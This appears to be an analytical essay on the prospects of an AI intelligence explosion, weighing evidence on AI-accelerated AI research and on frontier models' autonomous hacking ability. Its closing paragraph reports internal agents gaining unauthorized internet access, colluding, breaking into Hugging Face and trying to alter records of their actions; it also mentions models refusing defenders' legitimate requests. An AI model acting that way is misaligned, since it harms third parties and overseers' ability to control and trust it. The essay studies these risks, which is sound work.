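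In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is r > 1. If the elasticity is below 1 and computing power is fixed, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but fixed computing power would still make an explosion much harder. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share of the research input at about two-thirds, which cuts the effective r to a third of its value and brings all their estimates below 1.

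These calculations don't account for better software reducing the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers, which is one way around the limit. If efficiency doubles, and experiments of the same size are still worth running, the company can run twice as many experiments with twice as many researchers, so neither limits the other. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for both the experiment and the final training run, and the number of experiments per frontier model stays the same.

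How far automated research could speed itself up depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But other improvements show their value only at scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, and testing whether methods that work in small runs also work in large ones, though few organisations could afford the tests at frontier scale.

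Forethought originally guessed that r was between 1 and 4, after allowing for improvements that efficiency figures miss. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. The lower range seems about right given the present evidence, but it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

### What if research taste matters more than numbers?

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, once AI has automated coding, a company needs very little labour to try out ideas, but its computing power still limits its experiments. Adding more coders therefore helps less and less. Better research taste helps more than extra coders because it raises the value of each experiment.

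Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and an average researcher's choice of experiments produces two useful results. A researcher whose choices are four times as good would produce eight results on the same chips. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used a central estimate of 3.7 for this ratio between the best and the average researcher at a leading company, and later raised it to 4. An AI that is better at choosing experiments finds better software, which in turn produces an AI that is better still at choosing them. This loop can continue without more researchers.

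Whether automated AI research accelerates depends on how much better the best human researchers are than average ones, how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions (its "taste"), and how quickly useful ideas get harder to find. The forecasters estimated how quickly taste would improve from how fast AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on other measures, including games. This is a weak basis for the estimate, since playing a game gives quicker and clearer feedback than choosing a research direction.

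In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's estimates, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of the uplift to AI research faster than the last in 38% of simulations. These doublings are different from the workforce doublings in the table. In the median case, each took about 20% longer than the last. In 17% of simulations, the acceleration was at least as strong as in the project's earlier *AI 2027* forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

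The 38% comes from a test that leaves out new chips and further gains in coding, both of which the full model includes. Progress could therefore be fast even where taste alone wouldn't sustain it, so the 38% isn't the model's probability of rapid progress.

The forecasters' earlier simulations let AI researchers benefit from better software without first training a new model on it. Their 2026 version simulates the training runs, which makes progress after automation somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. After seeing early results from a new test, Lifland also used this update to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The 38% predates both changes, which have opposite effects on takeoff speed.

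### How much do long training runs slow the loop?

A new training method doesn't help the AI researchers until somebody has trained a model with it, and large runs can take three months or more. The table of doublings leaves out this delay, and with r = 1.5 it shows the tenth doubling taking four days.

Suppose instead that a company collects every improvement it finds and puts them all into a new model once every three months. With the same r of 1.5 and the same initial pace, the first new model would be 4.6 times as efficient as the original, the second 36 times, the third 635 times and the fourth about 41,000 times. A thousandfold gain would take a year instead of 4.4 months. Progress would still accelerate, because each new model would bring a bigger jump than the last. This example assumes that hundreds of times as many AI researchers could work at once without getting in each other's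 way, and that they would have enough experiments to keep them busy.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this delay in general, and calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. In the usual equations, every tiny improvement instantly helps to produce the next, so any r above 1 leads to infinite capability by some finite date. This is impossible if each trip takes at least a fixed time, because a limited number of trips fit into a year and each adds a finite amount.

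For AI capability to reach infinity by some date, the time each generation takes would have to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no such date. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the improvements would eventually add up to more than any given amount.

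Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself. Others take months, like pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements unless the slower parts also change. He thinks growth will most plausibly speed up at first, as AI replaces human researchers and shortens each loop. Growth would then settle at a much higher but steady exponential rate once the loops can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

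This makes the word "explosion" a bit misleading, but it isn't very reassuring. Even if automation only made progress ten times as fast and it never accelerated again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

A company can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by spending part of each efficiency gain on speed. Forethought gives the example of a thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency, which could make the next run a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. A company in a race would have good reason to do this, because a model that takes too long to train would be out of date before it was ready.

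### Data and the tasks AI can't do

More researchers and better algorithms may not help much without suitable training data. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there won't be enough new internet text to sustain even today's pace. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for models that already outperform them. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by training models on problems with checkable answers, and some parts of AI research allow the same.

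But data may also account for more of the past progress than the estimates of r suggest. If most software gains came from people collecting better data, automated researchers might not repeat them so easily. Ho and Whitfill suggest controlled experiments that hold the data fixed while changing the algorithm, or the reverse, to measure how much each contributed.

Another limit applies before AI has taken over all the work. Suppose AI does 95% of the research instantly and people still do the other 5% at the old speed, with none of the steps overlapping. Progress can then be at most 20 times as fast. At 99%, the limit is 100 times. As AI takes over more of the work, the overall speed depends increasingly on the last few human tasks. A forecast that starts from full automation leaves out the time it takes to automate those tasks, which could be long.

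The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model of the whole economy, automation gradually spreads through the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They calibrated the model on past automation, so its results may not apply to a laboratory where AI learns new tasks within months. In a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and others, an explosion can happen despite weak links if automation in both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. There is little data on which parts of AI research will take longest to automate.

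### When would it stop?

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because software can get only so much out of a given set of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation. Training compute and efficiency have together been growing about tenfold a year, so this would amount to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. The range rests largely on judgement, since nobody knows how efficient the best possible software would be.

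Progress could also stop well before that limit. Neural networks may be an inefficient way to build intelligence, or the available data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. Ord warns that measurements taken during an acceleration wouldn't settle how far it will go. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite, even though those first figures look like the start of a runaway process. Low returns over some period wouldn't rule out an explosion either, because higher returns later could make up for them. He suggests requiring companies to report how long each trip around the loop takes, which they could measure much more easily than r.

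## How good is AI at AI research now?

At leading AI companies, AI now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments. People still choose most of the research directions and decide which results to believe. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2026 it let outside evaluators study its internal data but kept much of that data from the public. Toner and colleagues had already warned that outsiders depend on whatever companies choose to release. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in looking advanced.

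### How much of the work does AI do?

In early 2025, before Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Company leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

These percentages don't show who decided what to build. In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure of how much AI research and development AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this measure, Claude did 1% of the work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads" (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

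A straight line through those two figures rises five percentage points a month and reaches 100% in November 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd similarly extrapolated Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But people presumably handed over the easiest work first, so the rest may take longer. And 26% of the work isn't necessarily 26% of the progress, because Claude could lead a thousand routine data-cleaning jobs while a person picks the one new training method that matters.

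Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. On the most open-ended problems, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions that month, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model also judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and in about two hours it found the one debugging setting causing the crashes, which would normally have taken two or three days.

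### How does AI do on research tests?

Anthropic gives each new model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't speed up 52-fold. But the person and the models started from the same code, and Claude is clearly superhuman at this task.

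Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times the hours the two people put in, with about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

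A third test measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a poor direction, showed models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, it would prefer the model's suggestion more than half the time overall only if researchers chose poorly at more than two-thirds of such moments.

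In OpenAI's own tests of AI self-improvement, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on fixing real research bugs, according to the model's September 2026 system card (its safety report). The score is probably less precise than the two decimal places suggest, since fixing 32 of 41 bugs would give the same figure. It is below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, although the company rates both this model and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

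Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reached the High level if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Fixing bugs is only part of that engineer's job, and a model that misses a fifth of them also needs an experienced person to identify the ones it missed.

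METR tests AI on longer tasks. It reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

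If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. At that rate, it would take about 11 months to pass the six weeks that Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needs, and almost three years to reach Lifland's estimate of ten years.

### Does eight times as much code mean eight times as much research?

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. People also use Claude for work they would otherwise never have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

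More code also creates more work for people. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure still means AI coding tools have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Who is right depends on whether more code can replace any of the other work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most double their research. That would require only twice as much code, so the rest of an eightfold increase would be useless.

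If more code can partly make up for less of the other work, the gain is larger. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives about 2.8 times the research. But one reader replied to Kwa that people can now test more product ideas, yet find good ones about as often as before.

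Staff estimates leave the question open. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the possibility that respondents mostly gave a general impression, however the question defined productivity.

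A month earlier, Anthropic had relied on an even smaller survey, of 16 employees, in its February 2026 risk report. It did so because its models were scoring near the maximum on its autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

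Controlled studies give a reason to distrust such impressions. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR had trouble repeating the experiment because many developers refused to work without AI, the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, and METR couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

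The 2025 result doesn't refute the fourfold estimate, because AI was much weaker then and the developers weren't doing frontier AI research.

### Has AI progress itself sped up?

In May 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become more productive, but that there probably hadn't been a large acceleration in AI progress. METR staff then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees.

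METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

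The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. This score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

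Part of the rise may also have been a one-off. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found, in *dprkay's Shortform*, that the data also fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. On this reading, progress still sped up, but by less. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the jump to human research. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no acceleration, but the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account.

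METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Even if METR is right about Anthropic, other companies may have sped up more or less.

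### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

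The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed the threshold.

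In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met it. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, rather than on what its current models had done. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, though the people who made it have seen the redacted data.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which reports how well OpenAI's successive base models predict the company's own code. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it three-quarters has a loss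 of 0.29.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* uses these figures to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power removes 10% of the avoidable loss, the first increase lowers that loss from 1 to 0.9, and the second lowers it only from 0.9 to 0.81.

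The sevenfold figure covers only the first stage of training, and a given drop in loss may bring a large or a small improvement in useful ability, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI has accelerated more than Anthropic. It also doesn't show the cause. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring a flood of pretraining advances as early as 2027, which suggests that the company expects most of AI's contribution to come later.

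### What does a doubling imply about researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra's estimate treats progress as the result of better software and more computing power. If software contributes between half and two-thirds of normal growth and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

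Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10. Each researcher would then do ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

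Anthropic employees informally report that the company's internal models speed them up about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But her estimate depends heavily on how much weight computing power is given. If experiments count for two-thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, labour has to speed up by the cube of 2 to 3, or 8 to 27 times, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Redwood Research has guessed that only about a fivefold speed-up is needed. The employees' figure could fit any of these estimates reasonably well, so it only weakly supports Cotra's.

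If METR is right that AI labour caused most of the acceleration, computing power limits research less than some pessimistic estimates imply. With an elasticity near zero, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar conclusion but warns that a chip shortage could still slow progress later. He treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

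### What do people still do?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

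A PhD student suggested that this might be so difficult because most research ideas are mediocre, and even experts with decades of experience have trouble recognising the few that are extremely valuable. Machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data, and the best ideas are exceptions. A researcher at a leading company was more optimistic, arguing that human time will stop being a major limit on progress once a model can judge its own answers.

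Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers know the latest models better, but some participants pointed out that companies have reasons to exaggerate and that believers tend to join them. The sample can't show how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and seven of them were recruited because they had published on subjects such as self-improving AI.

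The division between ideas and execution remains, although AI now does far more of the execution. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It also argued that this gap may not hold AI back much, because breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

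Judgement matters more in ordinary research than that argument implies. Somebody has to decide which of a hundred small improvements deserves a large training run. Lifland estimates that if an AI ran experiments flawlessly but chose them as an average researcher does, it would get only about a quarter as much from the same computing power as the best researchers do.

### Where is AI research between adequacy and supremacy?

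METR's figures allow a rough version of Cotra's removal test. On a scale where Anthropic's old pace is 1, its current pace is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, people without AI would progress at 1.2, at least once they got used to writing code by hand again. Removing the AI would therefore slow progress by about 40%. AI would reach parity only if it could keep up a pace above 1.2 without any people.

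AI almost certainly can't yet match humans at AI research, let alone surpass them. METR found that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

AI research is probably near adequacy, if not already past it, because adequacy requires only that AI produce some progress alone. The agents in the supervision project found a better method, and Claude can already make training code faster, though people chose the goal in both cases. A company with no people left might still see a few improvements before something broke that the AI couldn't repair.

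The next milestone may be the automated coder, an AI that matches people only at programming. Kokotajlo guesses that it would correspond to an uplift of about 20, roughly twice Cotra's estimate for Anthropic today. A rising share of AI-written code isn't enough to tell when AI has reached that milestone. If people contribute only a few decisions a week, AI will do nearly all the visible work whether those decisions are indispensable or worthless. To find out how much the decisions matter, a company would have to let AI run a whole research programme, including choosing what to study, and compare the results with those of a team that still included people.

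## How good is AI at security, and could that be decisive alone?

A break-in either succeeds or fails, so outsiders can measure AI's skill at hacking more directly than its skill at AI research. By December 2026, the best models could find unknown flaws in widely used software and take over a simulated company network without help. No public test has yet shown that they can beat an alert human security team. Defence is improving more slowly than attack, because AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them.

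### What does OpenAI mean by "Critical"?

Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. For cybersecurity, a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

1. Without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them.
2. It can devise and carry out a new attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

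OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it was still developing. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI has a commercial interest in calling its models powerful, but because of this rating it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work.

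The main evidence for the first condition comes from trials in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts watched the model for safety but couldn't give it ideas or steer its research. The model had the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents.

In the browser trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened system in less than 12 hours.

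These results are impressive because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily studied software. But two targets aren't "many", and the operating-system attack started from inside the machine, so OpenAI had to use judgement to reach the Critical rating from these trials.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two zero-days in doing so.

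### Irregular's tests

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table shows these results by difficulty, along with results from two smaller tests, all taken from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
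| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular predicted how difficult each challenge would be, but both models did better on the challenges it rated hard than on those it rated medium, so these levels are only a rough guide. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. None of its successes was against a fully hardened target, and one browser attack was tested with a protection switched off that ordinary users have.

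This seems to conflict with OpenAI's success against a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's toughest targets may have been better protected, or Astra may have needed the 64 sub-agents and long runs that OpenAI gave it. Either way, the first condition is harder to establish than the rating suggests.

### The Zero Energy test

The second condition has since had a more direct test. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one had no planted way in.

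The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but took 42.6 hours and $429. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to the fastest run.

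Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty. But progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's earlier, weakly defended network, and the institute reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

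The trend was steep before then too. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold a year.

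Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the December result. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public couldn't get the same help. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls, but no security team watching and responding.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately. It supports OpenAI's Critical rating and thinks the models could probably do more than this test required.

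### Would the models beat a human security team?

If nobody is monitoring a system, a model can attack it conspicuously and try again after every mistake. A security team could notice the attack, cut off the model's access and fix the weakness it used. If the team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would go unnoticed 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours 11% of the time. The 5% is invented, and a real attacker would try to lower it by being less conspicuous, which would probably slow the attack.

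Evasion is also the only skill in Irregular's tests where Astra barely improved on its predecessor. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its earlier test networks did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so those tests did not measure evasion.

The tests don't show that AI is better than organised human attackers either. Thesis9 points out that people spent five months building the network, not attacking it, though some news coverage compared that time with the model's five hours. A fair comparison would give a human team the same network and the same head start. Organised teams also choose whom to attack, keep their access for months and decide what to do with it, none of which is part of the test.

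Evidence from real attacks suggests that AI has so far increased the scale of attacks more than the skill behind them. Anthropic reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used an AI model to run most of an intrusion campaign against about 30 organisations. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls this the first publicly documented case of its kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

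By Cotra's definition, AI is past adequacy at attacking networks, because it can take over a network without human help. It may matter a great deal even if it is well short of supremacy. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts, and no government employs 6,000 expert teams. This gives small organisations, as well as large ones, good reason to worry. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that AI progress changes the risks for every organisation.

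### How many flaws do people find, fix and exploit?

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and in 2026 they found a record number. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast that about 66,000 flaws would be published that year, 46% more than first predicted. The forecasters attributed the rise partly to AI-assisted discovery and partly to changes in how people report flaws.

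Attackers exploit very few of the software flaws that are published. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found 495 flaws for which evidence of real-world exploitation first emerged in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The Next Web reported that Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

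That was a reasonable verdict on the first half of the year, when AI-found flaws clearly hadn't caused a wave of attacks. But the share of flaws exploited fell partly because people published 45% more flaws than in the previous six months. The number exploited still rose 10%. These figures also leave out any attacks that nobody noticed, and they end before OpenAI released Astra.

By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation, although the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected one. Three weeks later, the NCSC described AI-assisted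 attacks that used old weaknesses, so such attacks could increase even without newly discovered flaws.

### Why does repair lag behind discovery?

After an AI reports a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fix. AI can speed up the first two steps, but many projects have only a few maintainers who can approve a change. If a project receives 1,000 genuine reports a month and can deal with 300, its backlog grows by 700 a month. A model that finds more flaws would make the backlog grow faster.

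Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126, or about one in 180, had appeared in the public catalogue of flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, since some findings may be duplicates or false alarms, and companies often hold back details until a fix is ready.

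A fix protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. Until then, the hospital may be worse off than before the fix came out, because publishing it tells attackers that the flaw exists. Astra's perfect score on known flaws, even if memorisation inflated it, suggests that organisations will have less time to install updates than they used to.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC gives a broader reason why AI may help attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker can let an AI try something and accept the risk of crashing the target. A company that lets an AI act as freely on its own network risks shutting down its own business, so somebody has to approve the AI's changes and take the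 blame if they go wrong.

Safeguards against misuse can make this imbalance worse. Models often refused defenders' legitimate requests because these looked like requests for help with an attack. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes.

### Could security be decisive alone?

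The people who own an AI could also use hacking, one of the superpowers Bostrom lists, to steal a rival's best model, other companies' computing power or money. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and they give cyberspace as an example. They are writing about an intelligence explosion, but an AI that was superhuman only at hacking might be enough for this.

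OpenAI plans its safeguards around similar disasters: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that the UK could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. None of these would require an AI that is good at AI research.

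Escaping control would not be decisive alone. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents separate hacking tests. The agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated with one another, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that more capable systems might keep running outside their developers' control.

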